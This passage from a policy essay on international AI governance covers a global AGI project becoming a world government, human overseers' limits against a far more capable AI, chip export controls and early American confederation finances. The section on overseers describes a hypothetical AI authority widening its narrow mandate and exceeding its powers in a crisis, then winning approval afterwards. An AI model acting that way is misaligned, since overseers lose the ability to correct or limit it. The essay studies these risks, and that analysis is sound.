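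Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as his model, lost its dominance to competitors. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it began to compete with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001, under pressure from this competition and without the Cold War rivalry that had first motivated the United States. An AI project that could ban its competitors would avoid most of that pressure.

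### From the first AGI to a world government

In the Forethought note *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how such a project could come to rule the world. They assume that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can get an AI to pursue the goals they intend. The first project to build AGI must then decide whom the AI will obey. The most obvious arrangement is a written specification, with the project's governing board having the final say where the text is unclear or needs changing. The board would therefore control the AI and, through it, the more advanced systems it helps build.

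If AGI can do AI research, each advance may speed up the next in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and the project may have superintelligence while everyone else is far behind. Unless others quickly stopped it, the project would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that it might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to prevent rivals from building superintelligence. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but because that would be its own choice, it would in effect be a world government.

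The argument shows more convincingly that the project would be strong than that its board would escape its members' control. If governments appoint the board and the AI obeys whoever they appoint, a majority of those governments could still replace the board, though outvoted members and outsiders could not. But a board that expected to lose such a vote might change the AI's specification beforehand or order the AI to ignore the result.

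This outcome is more likely if AI improves faster, if the rapid improvement lasts longer, and if the project needs less from outsiders, because each of these gives the project more power relative to everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar think nobody can currently rule out an intelligence explosion that is extreme in all three respects, but they do not claim to know that one will happen. They call the note work in progress and hold its policy conclusions weakly.

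A private company is the type of developer least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and can take it over. No higher authority can take over a national government, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed for chipmaking, unless it shared the trained model. These threats work less well against a consortium, which has more force of its own, faces fewer possible enemies and may contain the whole supply chain. Forethought's list of founders includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because chipmaking depends on them. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would at first remain outside to make it easier for China to join.

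MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless prefer a consortium, because its members can check one another. In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the LessWrong version of their note, they suppose that a democratic country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to cooperate to do this, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The calculation treats the leaders' motives as independent. If a war scare had a 5 per cent chance of persuading every leader at once, the risk could not fall below 5 per cent however many countries joined. Adding members therefore strengthens the project's internal checks less than the footnote implies, and it also weakens the checks from outside.

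The excluded states would also have a reason to act early. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that these states might steal the project's models, take shortcuts on safety or attack its facilities to avoid living under a world government. A joint project might therefore create some of the defectors it was meant to stop, so MacAskill and Hadshar want it to offer outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

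### When staff can no longer refuse

Hume's point that even a despot has to persuade his guards would be weaker if AI could do the guards' work. Suppose that the authority has a force of 60 and that the seven smallest of the nine states, with a combined force of 45, try to remove it while the two largest stay neutral. The authority would win if it could use all of its force. The table shows how much it can use if some of its human staff refuse to take part.

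| Share of the work that machines do | A quarter of staff refuse | Half refuse | All refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| Half | 52.5 | 45 | 30 |
| 90% | 58.5 | 57 | 54 |

If machines do none of the authority's work, the seven states win when more than a quarter of its staff refuse. If machines do half the work, the states win only when more than half the staff refuse. If machines do more than three-quarters of the work, the authority wins even if all the staff refuse. The table counts all staff equally, which is too simple, since a few technicians who keep the machines running might matter more than thousands of soldiers.

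Inspectors and officials can resist in less dramatic ways. An inspector who sees the authority exempt a favoured member can tell her own government, and an official can delay an order until others have heard of it. Replacing them with AI would remove witnesses to abuse as well as people who might resist it. States would then find it harder to agree that an abuse had occurred, which they must do before they can act together against it.

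In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes formalizing the staff's power to refuse. She considers a project under the US government and lists internal power grabs among the emergencies the project should plan for. Technical staff would have a channel for disputing safety decisions, with a representative to protect their anonymity, and either staff or leaders could start an emergency pause. These rights offer less protection as AI takes over the research, because fewer people understand the work well enough to object. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a board of technical experts limit what the AI systems doing the research may do, and require closer oversight as those systems speed up the project.

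Human staff also make institutions change over time, since they retire and their successors want different things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could end this, because an institution run by AI could preserve its goals exactly and pursue them for millions of years. They think this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to found such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself. A global AI authority with a standing force would come close to fitting that description. States might then never be able to outlast a bad authority the way subjects have outlasted many bad rulers.

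The same stability could in principle help keep the authority removable. Developers might train AI soldiers to put the rules on dismissal above their commanders' orders, and the AI might follow those rules more dependably than people do. But in the arrangement that MacAskill and Hadshar consider most obvious, the board could rewrite the AI's specification. Before they had to rely on the AI, members would need to prevent such rewriting and verify that the AI had really learned to obey the rules.

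### Overseers who understand less than the authority

Verification gets harder as the gap in ability widens. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an AI far more capable than any human institution, with power over one limited task, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can legally suspend or replace it. Rost assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job, and asks whether people could still hold it to account.

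Rost draws a comparison with central banks, which elected politicians also cannot fully understand. A bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governors, see whether inflation is on target, and replace the people in charge. A weakness in one of these checks need not weaken the others. He argues that with a far more capable AI, all the checks depend on whether the overseers can judge its performance, so they fail together. Suppose, hypothetically, that three checks each miss an abuse 10 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it in one case in a thousand, but if they rely on the same understanding, they may all miss it in one case in ten.

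Rost adds that there is no equivalent to replacing personnel when the official is an AI. That seems too strong, because members could switch to a different AI model. But they would have to know that the old model had gone wrong and that the new one was better, and they might have only the models' own explanations as evidence.

He also describes how a narrow mandate could widen. Legislatures may voluntarily give the AI more tasks because it did the first one well. In a crisis, it may exceed its powers and win approval afterwards because its action worked. And since the boundaries between tasks are vague, it can often show that a neighbouring problem affects its assigned task. An AI that inspected data centres might detect cyberattacks passing through them, and governments might reasonably ask it to stop those too. Each step could be sensible and lawful, but each would make it harder for states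 to do without the authority.

Rost tests the arrangement against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct or shut it down, and finds that it fails four of them regardless of the particular design. He thinks institutional design might repair two of these failures by using several AI systems that check one another and an independent body that rules on the limits of the mandate. His conclusions apply most strongly where the AI itself holds power. Officials who use AI as a tool can still be questioned and dismissed, though this helps less if they cannot explain the advice they follow.

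### The case against a body that only forbids

An authority that only forbids advanced AI would still have to use some AI itself. Its staff would have to decide whether a new training method was harmless or a way around the limit, and they might have to examine thousands of projects. Finke points out that the AI states may lawfully use would also keep improving with better data and algorithms. Inspectors would therefore have to update their own tools to keep up with the people they inspect.

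Members could limit the authority to models they were free to use themselves. It would then gain no advantage over them, but a defector that had secretly trained a forbidden model might have better AI than the inspectors looking for it. Founders would have to accept that risk or let the authority build somewhat better AI for inspection alone, which would make it a small-scale builder of advanced AI.

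An authority that builds advanced AI may also find enforcement easier. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares verified limits on development with an "International Monopoly", in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. It argues that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but could weaken national sovereignty. One reason might be that the first successful cheat under a ban takes the lead, while a cheat under a monopoly must first overtake a well-funded project. Inspectors could then miss more small violations without disaster if the danger comes from a rival taking the lead. This would not hold if any superintelligence might escape control, because a cheat that finished second would also be dangerous.

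Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear case of great powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. States gave up biological weapons, but nuclear weapons already served the same purpose better. The American Acheson–Lilienthal Report on atomic energy concluded in 1946 that a system relying on inspection offered "no prospect of security" among rival nations. It preferred an international monopoly, which governments never created. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states tend to fear both arrangements because their rivals might cheat or capture the institution.

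If advanced AI could cure diseases or make countries much richer, a permanent ban would forgo more of those gains every year, and the incentive to break it would grow. Forethought has therefore argued against a blanket ban and for limits on only the most dangerous capabilities, with governments encouraging helpful ones through grants, prizes and promises to buy the results. Companies could develop the helpful capabilities, so the authority would not need to build anything. But it would have to tell helpful training from dangerous training, which is much harder than counting chips.

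Few proposed bans are meant to be permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting theirs when development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their possible conditions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They also foresee that leaders who fear a secret project may consider cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An authority that at first only forbade development might therefore begin building advanced AI, or hand its task to another body that does. States that had accepted a weak inspectorate would then face the dangers of a joint project, perhaps with less time to negotiate safeguards than if they had founded one at the start.

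States might also refuse to create a global project, because a successful one could become powerful compared with any single member. Finke thinks this makes it an unusual goal for a state to pursue. This should matter least to a state that expects to control the project, and MacAskill's plan gives the United States most of the votes partly to persuade it to join. Smaller countries have more to fear from such a project, though they might still prefer it to one that the United States ran alone. If an agreement made the project a condition for lifting the ban, their reluctance could keep the ban in place long after it was needed. Finke adds that if a particular state had to take part, it would have considerable influence over how long the ban lasted.

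## Enforcement by denying chips and chipmaking equipment

An authority needs some way to stop defectors, whether it only forbids advanced AI or also builds it. The mildest way is to withhold the chips they would train on. This needs no army, and suppliers can reverse it by resuming deliveries. But it also gives whoever controls the supply power over everyone who needs chips, so it may not escape the dilemma.

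### From lithography machines to finished chips

AI chip production begins with ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs. TSMC uses these machines to make nearly all leading AI processors. Manufacturers then join the processors to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processors busy. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

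Nvidia had about 70 per cent of the market for accelerators, the finished AI chips, in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Its share is likely to fall as Google, Amazon and other large firms design chips for their own data centres, but these firms still depend on the earlier stages of production. TSMC makes the custom chips of all five of the biggest cloud companies, so an embargo at TSMC would stop their supply as well as Nvidia's.

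| Stage | Main suppliers | What a defector loses | When it feels the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | New chip factories and, later, spare parts for old ones | After years |
| Fabrication | TSMC | New processors, once the current batch leaves the factory | After some months |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Usable accelerators, once stocks of memory run out | After weeks or months |
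| Finished accelerators | Nvidia (about 70%), Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | New deliveries | At once |

The times are rough and assume that the defector has not stockpiled. Withholding lithography machines is the slowest measure and the hardest to evade. Smugglers can move finished chips in ordinary freight, but a lithography machine is about the size of a bus, and its maker's engineers have to install and service it. Withholding the machines works well to keep a state from building its own chip industry, but it is too slow to do much against a state that is already training a forbidden model. Making an accelerator requires every stage of production, so completely cutting off any one stage eventually ends the supply.

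### Chips that a defector already has

An embargo stops deliveries but leaves existing chips running. How much this matters depends on how fast the world's stock of chips is growing. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, if no chips wear out, those less than a year old provide 70 per cent of capacity and those less than two years old provide 91 per cent. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales have grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grew at this rate, the figures would be 60 and 84 per cent.

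A state that can't buy new chips therefore falls behind quickly. After two years it has between a tenth and a sixth of the computing power it would have had by keeping pace with the rest of the world. That may satisfy a government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival, but an authority has to keep the defector below a fixed limit, and the chips already in the country may be enough to exceed it. At the rate given in the first section, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

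Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If the United States defected, an embargo would leave it with more chips than all other countries combined.

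Denial works better against latecomers. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An embargo that takes a year to slow such a developer would be quick enough if suppliers began it early and the developer started with few chips.

To enforce limits on the two leaders, an authority would also have to control chips that are already installed. Scher and colleagues propose finding these chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spying, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, then moving them to monitored sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds limits on how many advanced chips factories may produce, which would make it harder for a future defector to stockpile them lawfully.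 Some proposals would also fit chips with expiring licences or remote shut-off switches, so that an authority could block the use of chips already in place.

### What American export controls have done

The United States has withheld chips from China since October 2022 for its own ends, but no authority has ever withheld them to enforce a limit on AI. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the US controls a year later to close loopholes, extending them to more chips, chipmaking equipment and countries.

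In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration went much further with its "AI Diffusion" rule, which required licences to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule also required licences to export the trained parameters of unpublished models whose training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The United States was claiming the right to decide who anywhere could buy the chips needed to build advanced AI. In May, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

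The policy then loosened for a time. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists several conditions, including that the exporter show that the computing power it sends will not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive for use there. In May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences.

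Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad without importing them. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
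- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings.
- The licence requirement also applies to a data centre that takes on such a customer later, and to American chips inside foreign-made equipment.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American.

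The threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At the rate used above, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule is well suited to keeping Chinese companies from the largest training runs. But in 39 days the same chips would perform 10²⁴ operations, the most Scher and colleagues would allow anyone. An authority enforcing that limit would need a far lower threshold and have to check many more customers.

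It is too early to measure the rule's results, but there are some forecasts. Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the company who say it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. The News International adds that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes the company's worst case, but even then Moonshot would be expected to release new models about once a year.

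The case of a second Chinese company, Z.AI, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of scarce chips from other pressures. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times reports that the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a more capable model's answers. The November rule could now delay it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, Z.AI has partly made up for scarce chips with better methods, as a defector under embargo would try to do.

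Distillation would be less useful under a worldwide ban, because a defector that had reached the limit would have no stronger model to copy. Researchers at DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, estimated in October that losing distillation alone could increase their lag behind the best American models to nine months, from three to six. This suggests that the record of export controls may understate what denying chips and equipment could achieve if the leading developers had also stopped.

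### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese substitutes

Renting chips abroad, which the rules largely did not cover, is difficult to distinguish from smuggling in practice, because an inspector who finds an accelerator in Malaysia cannot see who is using it. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. The Business Times reported that Malaysia planned to put its data centres on alert over firms on American blacklists.

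Governments have responded by widening the controls to whole countries. When BIS added Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia to its licence list, Nvidia stopped shipping servers to all four, according to The News International. Most buyers there had presumably done nothing wrong. An authority that relied on denial would face the same pressure to restrict many innocent customers to reach a few dishonest ones, and everyone it restricted would have a reason to want it removed.

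No amount of control will account for every chip. If the world had ten million H100s and an authority tracked all but one in a thousand, 10,000 would be missing. A defector who collected them all could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month. That loss would be small by the standards of export control but serious for a ban with a low compute limit.

The larger threat to denial is a supply chain that the authority does not control. China's leading chip designer, Huawei, has worse chips than Nvidia and makes fewer of them. Combining these gaps, Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls hold back the steps that would help it most. This is good evidence that withholding equipment from a rival's chip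 industry works, though the effect takes years to appear.

One of Huawei's largest sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, shows how much a state can do with inferior chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the Memphis site described earlier, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Even so, if its chips ran as efficiently in training as those at Colossus 2, Horinger would need about a year to perform 10²⁷ operations, 37 days for 10²⁶ and roughly nine hours for 10²⁴. American controls have kept China behind the United States, but not below any limit that Scher and colleagues would consider safe.

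An embargo also gives its target a reason to build substitutes. Chinese companies that could have bought from Nvidia now buy from Huawei, which funds Huawei's next chips. China would keep this industry even if suppliers later resumed deliveries, so a second embargo would achieve less than the first. Founders of an authority would therefore want to save a full cut-off for serious violations, but the threat might still weaken over time as chips became easier to make.

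### How better algorithms weaken denial

Withholding chips limits how many operations a defector can perform, but better algorithms reduce how many it needs. If the number needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ after ln 100 / ln r years, or about 4.2 years if r is 3.

The true rate may be faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then compared models within three families, each of which its developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, to estimate how much capability extra operations alone add. Attributing the rest of the progress to algorithms and data, they estimated that the operations needed for a given capability fall about sixfold a year, which would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.6. But the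 three families gave very different answers, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

The table applies three of these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until 750 H100s can do it in a year | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
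| Sixfold | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Fiftyfold | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At a sixfold rate, a patient defector could therefore reach today's 10²⁶ capability in about three and a half years without owning enough chips to attract an inspection. This matters only if 10²⁶ operations with today's methods are enough to be dangerous, and nobody knows whether they are.

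One reason to expect a slower decline under a ban is that some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. A defector working in secret on a small scale would then gain less from new methods than the leading companies do. The difference would probably be smaller between runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ operations than in Davidson's example, where the runs are five powers of ten apart. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this effect.

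Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so an embargo should slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training of models. But his main point, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, makes denial look weaker. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure.

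Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some very capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects progress to speed up, even without larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

These disclosures alarmed some supporters of international limits. A LessWrong user wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that they were very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, because unmonitored chips might soon be enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so its strongest ones may have taken more than 10²⁶. Both could be right, because companies may still need enormous data centres to reach a new level of capability even as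 the computation needed to reach last year's level falls quickly. In that case, denial would work for longer against a defector that wanted to lead the world than against one that only wanted to reach a fixed level of capability.

An authority would have to know how fast this is happening, which is hard to find out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The indicators that companies publish may also disagree. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that one measure of OpenAI's progress, how well its models predict text before their final stages of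 training, has improved four to ten times faster in 2026 than in 2022–2025. Tests of what the models can do showed no similar acceleration.

An authority could respond by lowering its limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, and they note that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI law without a full vote of the European Parliament. But to offset a sixfold yearly improvement, the panel would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ operations to 10²² within 2.6 years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in 18 days. By then the authority would be supervising ordinary university laboratories, and its experts would have changed the rule without asking the members again.

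The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, which might include research on training one model across many small hidden sites. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. A successful ban would keep the limit on chips useful for longer. But inspectors would have to watch people and their ideas, which is more intrusive than counting machines. Members would also find it harder to tell whether the authority was abusing this power, since they could not easily judge whether a paper it had suppressed was dangerous.

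### Who gains power from a chokepoint

Denial has advantages over armed enforcement. An authority that withholds chips in error can send them later, but it can't undo the bombing of a city. It also owns nothing that it could use to conquer a member. Denial resembles contributed force in that the governments of the few countries whose companies supply the chips have to enforce the embargo on their own territory.

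Because an embargo is mild, officials may use it too readily. The conscientious officials in the earlier example yielded only when they were at least 91 per cent sure that a challenge was legitimate, because wrongly resisting did a tenth as much harm as wrongly yielding. If an embargo reduces the harm of wrongly resisting to a fiftieth of the harm of wrongly yielding, they should yield only when they are at least 98 per cent sure (50/51). They would then cut off nearly every challenger, including many with good reasons to object.

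A cut-off may also be hard to reverse, because the states that want it reversed may not be the ones that can reverse it. Making an accelerator requires every stage of the supply chain. If the chain has three stages, each with a single supplier in a different country, a coalition that wanted chips in defiance of the authority would need all three host governments to disobey. If each government independently has a 70 per cent chance of obeying an order to withhold its product, the chance that all three disobey is about 3 per cent, so the embargo is very likely to hold.

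Suppose that one stage has three interchangeable suppliers and that nobody controls the other stages. An embargo then works only if all three host countries obey, which has a 34 per cent chance. Adding suppliers therefore makes it easier for anyone to break the embargo and defy the authority, whether they are defecting or legitimately trying to remove it. The invented probabilities exaggerate the contrast, because allied governments tend to act together and because a factory with plenty of machines could keep producing for years after ASML stopped selling. But founders who want several suppliers at each stage, so that no country can cripple the authority, would have to accept weaker enforcement.

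The states that host the chip supply chain would have a power that others lack. In the nine-state example, eight states had the military strength to overthrow the authority, but that strength would not enable them to make chips. A small country with the only lithography company could matter more to the outcome than several large countries with none, and could demand better terms for its cooperation. Scher and colleagues partly accept this inequality. Their plan puts the United States and China in charge at first, and they expect to add other states with great power or specific leverage over AI development. A country with no chip industry would depend on the host states sharing its complaints.

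The United States has the strongest position. Nvidia is American, most installed chips are on American soil, and the November rule keeps in force an older rule that extends American controls to certain foreign-made chips anywhere in the world. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply the United States if it defected, but its existing data centres would keep running, and both countries depend on it for their defence. Denial would therefore be weakest against the state best placed to race. China would have little reason to trust this kind of enforcement, because the United States could use an embargo against it and would barely be affected by one itself.

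The history of the AI Diffusion rule gives some idea of how other states might end a host's control. Foreign governments objected to worldwide licensing, and Washington dropped it within four months. They had no vote on the matter, even though the outcome looks like a successful removal. A new American administration made the decision, and it was also listening to its own companies. Eighteen months later the same administration imposed new licences on five countries, again without their consent. BIS said in a press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council, where Malaysia and Brazil have no seat, had directed the writing of the November rule.

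Power over chips can also extend to the services that run on them. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Miotti reports that this forced the company to switch off Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos. Countries that rely on AI hosted abroad could lose access to it much faster than a chip embargo would affect chip buyers.

A host, or an authority with its support, could use this dependence to protect itself from removal. It could tell members that any state voting for dismissal will wait longer for its next delivery, and this threat can work without being carried out. In the earlier game with two blocs, if the threat raises the cost of resisting from 1 to 4, the chance of having an ally that an abused bloc needs before it resists rises from one-sixth to two-thirds.

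Denying chips works slowly, which gives some protection to countries trying to remove the authority. Their existing chips would keep running their banks and hospitals, so they could finish a three-month vote before an embargo did them much harm. They would be more exposed if they depended on permits that expired often, because the supplier's government could ask for something at each renewal. Samsung and SK hynix used to have standing American permission to bring chipmaking tools to their factories in China. They now have licences that last a year, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* points to the annual uncertainty this creates.

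Members could protect themselves by keeping a reserve of chips, but a reserve large enough to outlast a long embargo might also be large enough to train a forbidden model. If the authority controlled installed chips to prevent this, it could act within hours against a defector, but also against its own critics. Founders could instead require the hosts to resume deliveries whenever a set majority voted to dismiss the authority. If a host refused, the other members would have no chips to withhold from it and would have to use trade sanctions or force.

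## Confederations that could not enforce and federations that closed the exit

An authority with no chips to withhold would have to rely on appeals, trade sanctions and armies, as earlier unions of states did against disobedient members. The history of those unions is the nearest thing to a test of the argument that an authority able to enforce its rules can also resist removal. Much of it seems to support the argument. Several confederations could not make their members obey, and members ignored or ended them. Some of the federations that replaced them had that power and went to war to keep members in. But two large unions do not fit this pattern, and even where it holds, a strong central army was rarely what stopped members from leaving.

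### Requisitions under the Articles of Confederation

The thirteen American states fought most of their war of independence under a Congress that could not tax. The Articles of Confederation (1777), their first constitution, came into force in 1781. Congress divided its expenses among the states and sent each one a requisition, a demand for its share of money or soldiers. Article XIII required every state to abide by Congress's decisions, declared that "the union shall be perpetual", and allowed no amendment unless every state legislature agreed. But Congress had no way to force a state to pay.

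According to a 1786 circular to the state governors, reproduced in the archive Documenting the American South, Congress had asked the states for $11,977,062 since September 1782, and by June 1786 they had paid about $3.45 million, or 29 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because the total appears to include the requisition of August 1786, for $3,777,062, which no state could have paid by June. Without it, the states had paid 42 per cent. About a fifth of their payments came as certificates for unpaid interest on Congress's own debts. Over two and a half years, Congress had only $39,032 in coin left for its other debts after meeting the running costs of government. The circular warned that without a better way to raise money the confederacy "must inevitably be dissolved".

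Some states may have been unable to pay. Gold and silver had been scarce since the war began, according to *Financial History* (2015), the magazine of the Museum of American Finance. But Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, finds that after the war the states were better able to raise money and less willing to send it. When an armed rising in Massachusetts in 1786–87 threatened the states' common interests, they had enough resources to fund a national army against it, but each had an incentive to hold back (Cain and Dougherty 1999, *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*). *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) finds that, with one important exception, the data fit the view that states sent soldiers to the wartime army when it protected their own interests, rather than out of duty to the union.

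States could also meet their obligations in ways that weakened Congress. When Congress stopped paying interest on its domestic debt in 1782, Pennsylvania gave Congress's creditors in the state its own certificates instead. As *Financial History* explains, Pennsylvania then accepted the certificates as payment for a new state tax and counted them towards the money Congress had requisitioned from it. Congress received no coin, and its creditors had a reason to shift their loyalty to Pennsylvania. Members of an AI authority could similarly meet their obligations by supplying their own inspectors instead of money, but the authority would then know only what those inspectors chose to report.

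Congress asked for the power to tax imports in February 1781 so that it would have its own income, but the proposal failed in December 1782, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*. Congress tried again in 1783. The economist Thomas Sargent recounts in *United States then, Europe now* (2011) that twelve states agreed each time and one refused, first Rhode Island and then New York. In 1786 Congress considered charging states 10 per cent a year on late payments, according to the Tax Foundation. But a state that had ignored the requisition could have ignored the charge too. The charge would have come to about $475,000 a year on the arrears described above, excluding the August requisition, which was more than the civil government was expected to cost in 1786.

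Sargent points out that the Articles of Confederation suited people who wanted a central government that would find it hard to tax, spend and borrow. *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation? It Just Ain't So!* argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money was a benefit of the system. Members that distrusted the central government could withhold money instead of fighting it, but they could also do so merely because they wanted others to pay.

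### Madison on distrust and Hamilton on coercion

In April 1787, a month before the convention that drafted the US Constitution, James Madison listed the defects of the Articles of Confederation in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. He gave three reasons why states would not reliably obey Congress. First, every general measure hurts some states more than others. Second, local politicians exaggerate the difference or imagine one. Third, the states' distrust of one another may keep any of them from complying, "although it should be the latent disposition of all".

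In an invented example of how distrust can spread, one of the thirteen states stops paying for reasons of its own. Another will stop once one state has defaulted, another once two have, and so on up to the last, which will stop only when all the others have. The first default then leads to twelve more. If the state that reacts to one default had waited for two, the first state would have been the only one to stop. An AI authority might therefore prevent more violations by reassuring its most suspicious members than by threatening its least reliable one.

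Madison also wrote that the ideal government would be neutral enough to stop one part of society from invading the rights of another, and "at the same time sufficiently controuled itself". An AI authority would have to meet the same two requirements. He thought a large republic came closer to this ideal than a small one, because people with a common interest in oppressing others would find it harder to combine. Size would help an AI authority's members only up to a point, since a large and varied membership would also find it harder to combine against the authority.

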